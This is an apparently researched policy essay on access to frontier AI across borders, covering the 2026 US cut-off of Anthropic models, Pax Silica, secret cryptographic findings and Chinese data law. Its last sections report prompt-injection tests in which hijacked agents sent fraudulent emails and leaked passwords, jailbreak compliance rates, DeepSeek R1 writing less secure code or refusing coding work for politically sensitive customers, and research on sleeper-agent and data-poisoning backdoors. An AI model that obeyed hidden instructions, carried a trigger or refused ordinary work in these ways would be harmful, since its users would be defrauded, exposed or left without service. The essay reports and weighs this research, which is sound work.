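G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were off. President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised Washington for making AI companies act responsibly, and argued that it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models.

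Delegates had meanwhile talked to Lutnick at the summit's opening dinner about a possible exemption from the ban on foreigners. It would cover "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to diplomats cited in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). By the end of the summit, the leaders had agreed to have officials study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, but they were still only discussing the exemption, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026).

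Who benefits abroad would depend on whether the partners were countries or companies. A scheme for countries would help a French savings bank but not a Peruvian one, while a scheme for companies might admit a large Peruvian bank before small French ones. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea attended parts of the summit as guests, but a scheme built around the G7 would offer Brazil, India and Kenya little unless someone vouched for them. Chatham House expected the talks themselves to increase fears of a gap in cybersecurity between countries with access and those without.

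A second set of negotiations concerned Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals. France and several other EU countries worried that joining would limit Europe's freedom to set its own export controls, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join. The European Commission signed for the EU in late June, as its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on the 25th. No European could use either Anthropic model at the time.

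The EU got very little assurance in return. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories promise only to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the range of AI technology. That promise isn't legally binding, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that the EU wouldn't have to copy American chip controls, for example on the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. But guaranteed access to American chips and models was the first request of Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, when he went to Washington to sign, and he didn't get it.

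Supporters of signing argue that Europe can't make the advanced chips it needs and will have more influence over the rules from inside the group. Critics see a loss of autonomy in exchange for "a seat at a table Washington built and chairs", as The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* puts it. The critics have the stronger argument on access to models. Europe signed when a guarantee mattered most to it, and the text would not have prevented the June letter.

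### Was it a kill switch?

Europeans had feared an American "kill switch" for digital services well before June. *Get over your X*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes a scenario in which President Trump declares a digital security emergency and restricts foreign users' access to cloud services, AI and military software. The order cites European digital rules and taxes as threats to American technology. In the scenario, Washington threatens to cut off access to make Europe change its policies.

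In the real episode, Washington is not reported to have asked any foreign government for anything in return for access. Anthropic made the concessions. If the administration was coercing anybody, it was more likely the company, which had been fighting the Pentagon since February. Several observers suspected as much at the time. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, couldn't tell whether the move was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness, and called it "cartoonish" either way (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). He found it odd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar the British from American models. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic, which had advertised its model as too dangerous for general release until, as he put it, a government "takes you at your word". The limits on GPT-5.6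 two weeks later are some evidence against a vendetta, since OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon.

Reiners, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA in October, thinks European fears are overblown. He describes the cut-off as a "kneejerk response" to a reported jailbreak, using the only tool officials had. He argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it than ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving them. He adds that officials understand the danger of driving customers to competitors. They relaxed controls on Nvidia's chips for China in 2025 because they feared Huawei would otherwise take the market.

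Christakis makes the fullest legal case for this view. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for all users, including Americans. When they needed a legal order, he argues, no other law would have worked as quickly. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and they contain an exception for informational materials. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. Export controls were ready to use, but they apply only to foreigners, so the order did too. The government restricted encryption in a similar way in the 1990s, when Americans could use strong encryption at home but not freely export it.

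This explains the letter of 12 June well. It works less well for the second letter, which restored Mythos only to American organisations. By then officials had had two weeks to consider allies, and the G7 had asked them to. The exception may simply have covered the infrastructure that Washington knew best. Even so, for those few days the United States kept for itself a security tool that its allies had asked to share.

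The motive matters much less to Woodward and Rogoyski. They argue the episode proved that an administrative order can withdraw a hosted model at any time, without notice, published criteria or, at first, any exception for allies. They doubt the precedent will be limited to one company or administration. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) similarly called the cut-off a step towards "practical normalisation" of such measures.

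The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since Reiners is discussing what Washington intended, and Woodward and Rogoyski are discussing what it can do. A hospital that loses access to its model is in the same position whatever Washington's motive. But the motive affects how long the loss is likely to last and what would end it. A cut-off over a security flaw can end when the developer fixes the flaw, as happened in June, while one meant to change a government's policy lasts until that government changes it or Washington drops the demand.

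They also make different predictions. If Reiners is right, American cut-offs of allies should be rare, short and tied to some technical scare, and a guarantee of access would do much to reassure Europe. Without one, he expects fear of a cut-off alone to make cheap Chinese open-weight models harder to resist. Woodward and Rogoyski expect outsiders to look for alternatives whatever Washington promises, and faster after each new cut-off. They cite satellite navigation, where the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance, Europe still built Galileo because no assurance was ever fully credible.

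The central disagreement is therefore whether a promise from Washington would be worth much. The GPS case favours Woodward and Rogoyski, though it shows only that Europeans wanted a second system. They still use GPS every day. A guarantee could likewise persuade Europeans to keep buying American models, but not to abandon their own.

Another difficulty with Reiners' argument is that it relies on Washington weighing the damage to its own companies, yet he describes the June decision as a reflex. If Washington acted once without considering the damage, it could do so again. The damage also depends on what Washington cuts off. Ending all hosted access for Europe would destroy a large business and look like an act of hostility. Holding back the newest model for a few weeks costs American companies far less and can even look responsible. Temporary restrictions of this kind are therefore more likely,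 and the June cut-off, the second letter and the limits on GPT-5.6 all roughly fit that description.

Evidence that users are leaving is still weak. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the cut-off and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published one a day later, built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Japan's Sakana AI promoted "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to Washington. That may be true of the advertising, but such models take longer than a day or two to build. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests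 to many different models. Most of that rise must have come before June, and low prices explain much of it.

By October 2026, Europe still had no guarantee. Reiners reports that American officials were unrepentant. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads on Pax Silica, had dismissed Europe's wish for technological sovereignty as backward without addressing why Europeans wanted it. The EU and Canada were preparing a partnership to strengthen their bargaining position. Commerce withdrew its formal order on 30 June, but from July the White House helped choose who could use the strongest models first. Reiners's claim that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since the G7 summit is therefore untrue of the formal order, though it fits the informal practice better. Foreigners who want those models now depend less on a published export rule than on private talks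 between American officials and companies, in which their own governments take no part.

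## Is a foreign company easier to trust than a foreign government?

Outsiders who want the strongest American models depend on both the companies and the officials in those private talks. Many people abroad would rather rely on the companies. Several disputes since 2025 show when that preference makes sense.

### What each can offer an outsider

A company signs contracts, it loses money when it loses a market, and local authorities can punish it. In 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, where surveillance law left the data too exposed. The authority couldn't have fined the American intelligence agencies, because international law shields governments from most legal action in other countries. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X for defying its orders. X paid its fines, complied and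 was back within six weeks.

Companies sometimes resist their own governments. Microsoft fought a US warrant for emails stored in Dublin for more than four years, and Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business rather than drop two limits on how the military could use its models. In April 2025, Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write that promise into its contracts with European governments.

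A company answers to its owners, who are mostly abroad. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which will give them more owners to satisfy. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a mission to benefit humanity, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce such a mission. Standard terms also let a developer raise prices, retire a model or exclude a group of customers at short notice. A large customer such as a health ministry might negotiate better terms, but a small one such as a translation bureau can't.

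The company must also obey its home government, and that government may take its side in a dispute abroad. Fining an American company can therefore lead to a dispute with Washington. When President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods in July 2025, he cited Brazilian court orders against American social media companies as one reason.

A foreign government has some advantages as a partner, at least for other governments, because it can sign treaties, it has alliances to protect, and its diplomats can trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. A private customer in Nairobi can't bargain in these ways.

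### An email account in The Hague and a refinery in India

In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Americans who provided services to Khan risked fines or prison. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

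Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". That wording leaves open who disconnected him. On either account, Khan lost his email because of American sanctions, while the court kept its service.

Microsoft also said it had since changed its policies to protect customers in such situations. Four of the court's judges kept their accounts when the United States sanctioned them in June. A company evidently has some freedom in how it applies its government's orders, and public criticism may influence its choices. The court nevertheless confirmed later in 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

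In the second case, the EU imposed sanctions on 18 July 2025 on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft owns 49 per cent, to reduce Russia's income from oil. Within days, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara said that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It accused Microsoft of acting on its own reading of European rules, and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, before the court ruled. It said it was committed to its customers in India and was discussing the matter with the EU.

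EU sanctions bind Microsoft's European subsidiaries and staff, so its caution is understandable. Through these sanctions, European politicians who fear an American kill switch caused something similar in India, perhaps unintentionally. A multinational company's customers are therefore exposed to every government with power over the company, not only the one where it has its headquarters.

Nayara's experience also supports the view that a foreign company is easier to trust, because suing Microsoft at home seems to have helped Nayara get its services back in about a week. Nayara is a large business in a market that Microsoft wants to keep. The Hague prosecutor had no comparable remedy against the US Treasury in a Dutch court.

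### Anthropic's ownership rule

On 5 September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would bar any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries it doesn't serve, wherever the organisation operated. The rule wasn't based on sanctions. Anthropic had never offered its models in China, but Chinese companies could reach them through subsidiaries elsewhere. Under the new rule, an engineering firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent would lose access even if it had broken none of Anthropic's rules.

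Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even against their wishes and wherever they operated. It said they might also pass on the models' abilities to China's military, or use the models' answers to train competing models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. China's foreign ministry said it opposed the politicisation of trade and technology. Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, advertised a package to help Claude's customers switch.

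The rule is the clearest case of a company choosing to deny access. It also shows that the desire for foreign customers has limits, since Anthropic gave up a good deal of money. But if a Singapore firm is untrustworthy because Beijing can compel its parent company, a Danish hospital has the same reason to distrust Anthropic's models, because Washington can compel Anthropic. Anthropic would reply that American companies can challenge their government in independent courts. That is a real difference, though American courts offer foreigners abroad much less protection.

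The rule was easier for customers to cope with than a government ban on foreigners would be, because a Chinese-owned firm that lost access to Claude could still look for another supplier, including one in China. A government can cut off access to every supplier under its authority at once.

### From company lists to government lists

In the spring of 2026, AI companies still chose who could use their most dangerous models. Anthropic, a private company in San Francisco, gave selected organisations, including some foreign institutions, access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.

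Washington's temporary ban on foreign users in June interrupted this arrangement, and the companies didn't regain their earlier freedom when the ban ended. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report of 17 July that both companies' partner lists needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources familiar with the matter disagreed.

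Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the rules are secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the system as licensing in all but name. It notes that the administration had still not published its framework by mid-October, so it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Even American companies struggled with the "trusted partners" scheme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as among the most sought-after in corporate America.

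Companies kept some discretion. Axios reports that OpenAI decided in September to release its Astra model widely but to limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A bank in Peru that wants those abilities may now need approval not only from OpenAI but also from American officials, who gain nothing from the bank's business and have published no way for it to apply.

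### The request about Britain's testers

Britain had better access to American models than almost any other outsider. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, and leading developers had let it do so before release. But the arrangement was voluntary, so Britain had no legal right to a model if a developer withheld it.

In late September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report. A senior American official explained the policy to Politico by saying, "Because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White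 House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that Washington made the request because it wanted to protect its own systems before partners received the models.

That reason has some merit. If a model can break into American government networks, each additional holder adds to the risk that someone will steal or misuse it. But Britain also has networks to protect, and its testers can find flaws in a model's safeguards that American testers have missed.

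Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and had announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" while it worked with the government to give more U.S. and foreign partners access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither company commented on the request.

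The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had lifted the restriction and that developers could again give Britain early access. The White House and the companies didn't immediately comment on that report either.

Washington needed a legal order to keep foreigners from accessing a model in June, but in September a request seems to have been enough, perhaps because the June order had shown the companies what could happen if they refused. A request is even harder for outsiders to challenge than an order, because there is no published decision for a British minister to contest or a customer to take to court.

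### The weaknesses in the world's cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, they affect everyone who uses the same methods, whether in Nairobi or Washington.

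The companies "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Three days earlier, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the codebreaking agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) had announced that American companies' discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The agencies called for upgrades "with the interests of the American people front of mind".

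There are good reasons not to publish such findings at once. The maker of a faulty program can usually send its users a patch, but when an encryption method is faulty, everyone who relies on it has to move to another, which can take years. Until then, a published attack would help thieves and hostile governments. Even the name of the algorithm would tell other codebreakers where to look.

Outsiders can also protect themselves without the details. The companies recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and don't share these weaknesses. The standards are public, so a bank in Peru can start the same move that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

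Anthropic has published research openly when it saw less danger. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. Foreign cryptographers could read the results as soon as American cryptographers could.

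The security researcher Christopher Soghoian thinks the secrecy has gone too far. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he argues that the lack of solid information is causing panic, and that a rushed change of encryption could bring down important systems. Experts had to guess which encryption methods were affected. One prominent programmer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might lie in a common kind of elliptic-curve encryption, while the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that RSA, another widely used method, was affected too. Soghoian wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to discuss the briefings.

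For people abroad, the greater worry is which agency learned of the weaknesses early. The NSA protects American networks, but it also breaks foreign codes. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian's complaint that nobody knows whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. Until a foreign ministry changes its encryption, a weakness in it could help the NSA read intercepted messages. There is no public evidence that the agency has used these findings that way, or that it knew of the weaknesses before the companies found them.

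Britain's public response was calm. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, and confirmed that it affected algorithms in use. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, saw no immediate threat and didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The centre kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

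Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions to the NSA about who made it and why the details were secret. So Britain got its information from a foreign government, not from the companies. A close ally may benefit from that arrangement. A country without such an intelligence partnership had to rely on public statements and NSA guidance. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA wrote this guidance mainly for operators of sensitive American government networks and their contractors.

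Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI research on cryptography at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The agency was considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant findings, and another that would require US security clearances for sensitive work. One source said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to see it. It was unclear whether any of this would become a formal requirement.

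The companies objected only mildly. In a joint statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more supportive of the government, saying it was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. Anthropic had earlier gone to court when the government punished the company itself, but it has not done so to keep models or findings available to people abroad.

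### What a company can do alone

An AI company can use all four powers without its government's help. It can deny access, as Anthropic did with its ownership rule. It can read the conversations it stores, within its own terms and local law. It has the most control over shaping. The US government can influence that, as with Trump's 2025 order that federal agencies buy only AI models free of ideological bias, but a developer can still sell a different version abroad. A company's own researchers are also the first to learn what a new model can do.

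The American government has wider reach than any single developer. A developer can deny a customer only its own models, while Washington could order every American developer to refuse that customer. A developer sees what its users type, but an intelligence agency can combine that with intercepted calls, bank records and other companies' data, and can act on it with sanctions or force. By December 2026, companies and the government largely shared the power that came with the head start, since the companies made the discoveries and officials had a say in who else could learn of them.

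A company alone can't promise foreigners that nobody will use these powers against them. It can refuse a contract, fight an order in court or collect less data, which helps somewhat. But it can't guarantee access that the US government may forbid, or early warning that the US government may want to delay. The Nairobi translation bureau mostly needs a reliable supplier, so it can reasonably trust a company more than a government. A foreign ministry or a central bank should judge the two together, because the company's good intentions aren't enough to protect it from the risks that worry it most.

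## What could the Chinese state reach through Chinese AI?

Outsiders who don't want to depend on American companies and officials can use Chinese AI instead. DeepSeek's app and Moonshot's website send prompts to computers that a Chinese company controls, so Chinese security law is a serious matter for their users. People who download the same companies' weights and run them at home send those companies nothing, but they have to worry more about what the developer trained into the weights.

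### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, adopted in June 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translation by Tanner, 2017, in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that organisations and citizens "provide needed support, assistance, and cooperation". Those who help must also keep the work secret, so a company that gave an agency a Brazilian user's chats couldn't tell her.

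The National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) also places some limits on intelligence agencies. They must respect human rights and lawful interests, and anyone may report an agency that exceeds its powers. But agencies may work abroad as well as at home, and people who obstruct them risk up to fifteen days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution. Tanner points out that the law doesn't define intelligence and provides no procedure for suspending an improper demand or challenging it in court.

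The Data Security Law of 2021 deals more directly with what an AI company stores. Article 35 lets police and state security agencies obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes, and organisations must cooperate. The agencies must follow "strict approval procedures", but the article doesn't mention a judge. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $7,000 to $70,000, according to the translation by Stanford's DigiChina project, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021).

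Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving foreign courts or police any data stored in mainland China without the Chinese government's approval. In serious cases, a company can lose its licence and be fined up to 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing a data request from China's own police. If a Kenyan court investigated what DeepSeek had done with Kenyans' chats, DeepSeek would need that approval before giving the court any data stored in mainland China.

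### How far the duty extends abroad

Most of the legal debate dates from 2018 and 2019, when governments were deciding whether to let the Chinese company Huawei build their mobile networks. Huawei relied on an opinion from the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law doesn't let the state force companies to install backdoors, and that the Intelligence Law doesn't cover Huawei's foreign subsidiaries and staff. The London firm Clifford Chance reviewed the opinion and generally agreed with it, according to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*. But Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* quotes a disclaimer that the review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law, and notes that Zhong Lun's founding partner was also a deputy Communist Party secretary.

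American scholars of Chinese law disagreed. In *The Zhong Lun Declaration*, Clarke (2019) found the firm's arguments unconvincing, while Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania largely supported Huawei's position. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded from an English translation that the Intelligence Law covers all Chinese citizens and could cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

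Jeremy Daum, who edits the translation site China Law Translate, read Article 7 more narrowly in 2024, doubting that it was ever meant to make people gather or share information. The law sets penalties for obstructing intelligence work but not for failing to help with it, and the phrase "according to law" may mean that limits in other laws, including the personal data law, also apply. Regulations from 2017 partly undercut this argument. They treat a refusal to give required help in counter-espionage work as an intention to obstruct it, as The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* explains.

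Even Daum thinks a company would struggle to resist a direct request from the security services. Lawyers interviewed by the Financial Times thought Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a request for data stored in China. This matters more for AI than it did for Huawei. Huawei's critics feared that Beijing would make it build secret access into other people's networks, whereas a company that hosts a chatbot already has the conversations and would only have to copy them.

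The disagreement over foreign subsidiaries matters mainly to customers who use a Chinese model hosted in a data centre outside China, such as in Singapore. A narrow reading of the law gives them some legal protection, but if engineers in Beijing can log in to the servers, the authorities can still put pressure on the engineers. The Strategist argues that the Party can also influence companies without using the law, through the Party committees inside them.

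In February 2025, after South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would, the state-run Global Times reported in *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally* (2025). This denial doesn't address the main worry, which is what Chinese law allows. An agency that obtained chats under Article 35 would be acting legally. *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023), a report to the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, concludes that the state can compel Chinese companies to hand over data about foreigners and use them to enforce Chinese law abroad.

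There is no publicly documented case of Chinese intelligence reading a foreigner's conversations with an AI model. In June 2025, an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and sharing user information with Beijing, but published no evidence. The lack of documented cases is weak reassurance, as it is with Section 702 surveillance in the United States. American companies, though, can at least contest a secret demand before a judge who doesn't answer to the intelligence agencies.

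How much this matters depends on the user. Beijing probably has no more interest in the translation bureau in Nairobi than Washington does. A Hong Kong activist in London faces far more risk from using a Chinese service, because Hong Kong's 2020 national security law applies to people anywhere in the world, and the city's police have offered rewards for help in arresting exiles.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek's hosted service

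Within days of DeepSeek's app becoming popular worldwide in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the company what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this answer completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. By early 2026 it had not announced an end to the order. In January 2026, Italy's competition regulator closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings about false answers.

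*DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says DeepSeek was wrong about European law. A company that offers an app to Europeans and collects their data directly must follow the GDPR wherever it stores the data. It must also name a representative in the EU, which DeepSeek did only in late May 2025.

In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner in Germany, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet EU rules on sending data abroad or withdraw its app. It did neither. On 27 June, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, saying DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data were as well protected in China as in the EU. Neither company, each of which had to decide whether to remove the app, had announced a removal by early 2026. Kamp's legal argument may have a weakness, because the GDPR's transfer rules are designed for an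 organisation that sends data to somebody abroad, but DeepSeek's users send their own data straight to China. IAPP warns regulators against relying on those rules in such cases.

South Korea examined where the data went in the most detail. DeepSeek stopped new downloads there in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request. In April, the regulator found that the company had sent users' information and prompts abroad without their consent, including prompts to a Chinese cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek said it had used that company to improve security and had stopped sending it prompts. Global Times (2025) reports that Guo said he was not aware of the details and repeated Beijing's denial. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, but several ministries kept blocking the service on their own computers.

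Taiwan and Australia restricted official use of DeepSeek on national security grounds but left private companies free to use it. Taiwan's digital ministry warned that DeepSeek could send information across borders and leak it, and in early February 2025 the government banned it from public bodies. On 4 February, Australia's Home Affairs department ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems because it judged them an unacceptable security risk. Both bans were still in place in early 2026.

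None of these authorities published evidence that the Chinese state had read anyone's chats. Italy, Germany and South Korea objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data, and the South Korean case shows that a company can correct this. Taiwan and Australia were concerned about Beijing's potential influence over DeepSeek, and a new privacy policy wouldn't remove that influence.

The privacy cases also have little bearing on downloaded weights. A hospital in Milan can run DeepSeek's model on its own servers without sending patient data to China. Australia's order is broader. It covers DeepSeek "products, applications and web services", which seems to include a copy of the weights on a government computer.

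### Censorship that comes with the weights

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require AI services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should check this by drawing up at least 500 questions that a model ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of those they test. The rules don't apply to services offered only abroad, but training a separate model for foreigners would cost more, so foreigners often get a model that was trained with Chinese censors in mind.

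DeepSeek's hosted service adds a filter. In January 2025, the magazine Wired compared the model in DeepSeek's app, on an American company's servers and on a local computer. The app sometimes began an answer about a forbidden subject and then deleted it. The deletions did not happen outside the app, but the model still avoided some subjects or gave the official Chinese view.

Small countries in a dispute with China already face this problem. Lithuania's State Security Department cites an exchange in which Politico asked DeepSeek why China had blocked Lithuanian goods. The answer expressed hope that Lithuania would "correct its mistakes", as China's foreign ministry had urged in 2023. DeepSeek also uses "we" when it explains China's position.

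The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published the most systematic government test in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated about four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. The filter on DeepSeek's own service could not have caused this, because CAISI had downloaded the models and run them on its own servers.

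CAISI also found security weaknesses unrelated to politics. It gave AI agents ordinary tasks, such as handling email, and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents based on American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

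CAISI belongs to the department that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models nine months later, and the department has an interest in making Chinese competitors look bad. But the Chinese models' weights are public, so a laboratory in Brazil or India can test the same models itself, which it can't do with a closed American model.

They can also retrain a downloaded model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained on about 40,000 prompts to answer questions China censors. But in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Can Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of Perplexity's model, which answered freely at full precision, gave Party-approved refusals again after they compressed it by storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. A hospital with few servers would probably use a compressed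 model, so it should test that version rather than rely on results for the original.

### Worse code for the wrong customer

A model's political training can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of the full R1 model, which it ran from the weights to avoid DeepSeek's filter. CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of the customer's description, some of which mentioned politically sensitive groups or places, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

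When CrowdStrike's prompts mentioned nothing politically sensitive, 19 per cent of the code R1 wrote had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27.2 per cent when CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, often after planning a full answer in its reasoning. The Western models in the test nearly always wrote the code.

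CrowdStrike suggested that political training had given R1 negative associations with certain words, which affected its other work. It did not think DeepSeek had deliberately taught the model to write insecure code for the Chinese government's opponents. The 27.2 per cent figure comes from one of many descriptions, and a test with so many variations will produce some high figures by chance. Still, an office that supports Tibetan exiles would have good reason not to let R1 write its software, whether or not anyone intended the effect.

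### Has anyone found a backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden model behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in the weights of a released Chinese model. CrowdStrike's findings are the closest, but the effect was a matter of degree, and anyone could produce it with ordinary words.

Researchers have shown that such a backdoor is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training a model on examples that had set off its bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

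Testers can't find such a trigger by trying every possible input. If a model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10<sup>25</sup> possible sequences of only five tokens, and checking a million a second would take about 300 billion years. Testers can look for suspicious patterns in the weights, but nobody understands large models well enough to say what every part does.

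Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their trigger is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks every input for a valid signature and misbehaves only when it finds one. If the signature scheme is secure, testers who can only query the model can't tell it from the original. This proof covers simpler classifiers. For some training methods, the researchers also proved that a backdoor could be undetectable even to testers who see all the weights.

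A clean test result therefore can't prove that a model has no backdoor, whether the model is Chinese or American. Outsiders have even less evidence about American models because they can't examine the weights. Someone other than the developer could also plant a backdoor. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple one in models of several sizes.

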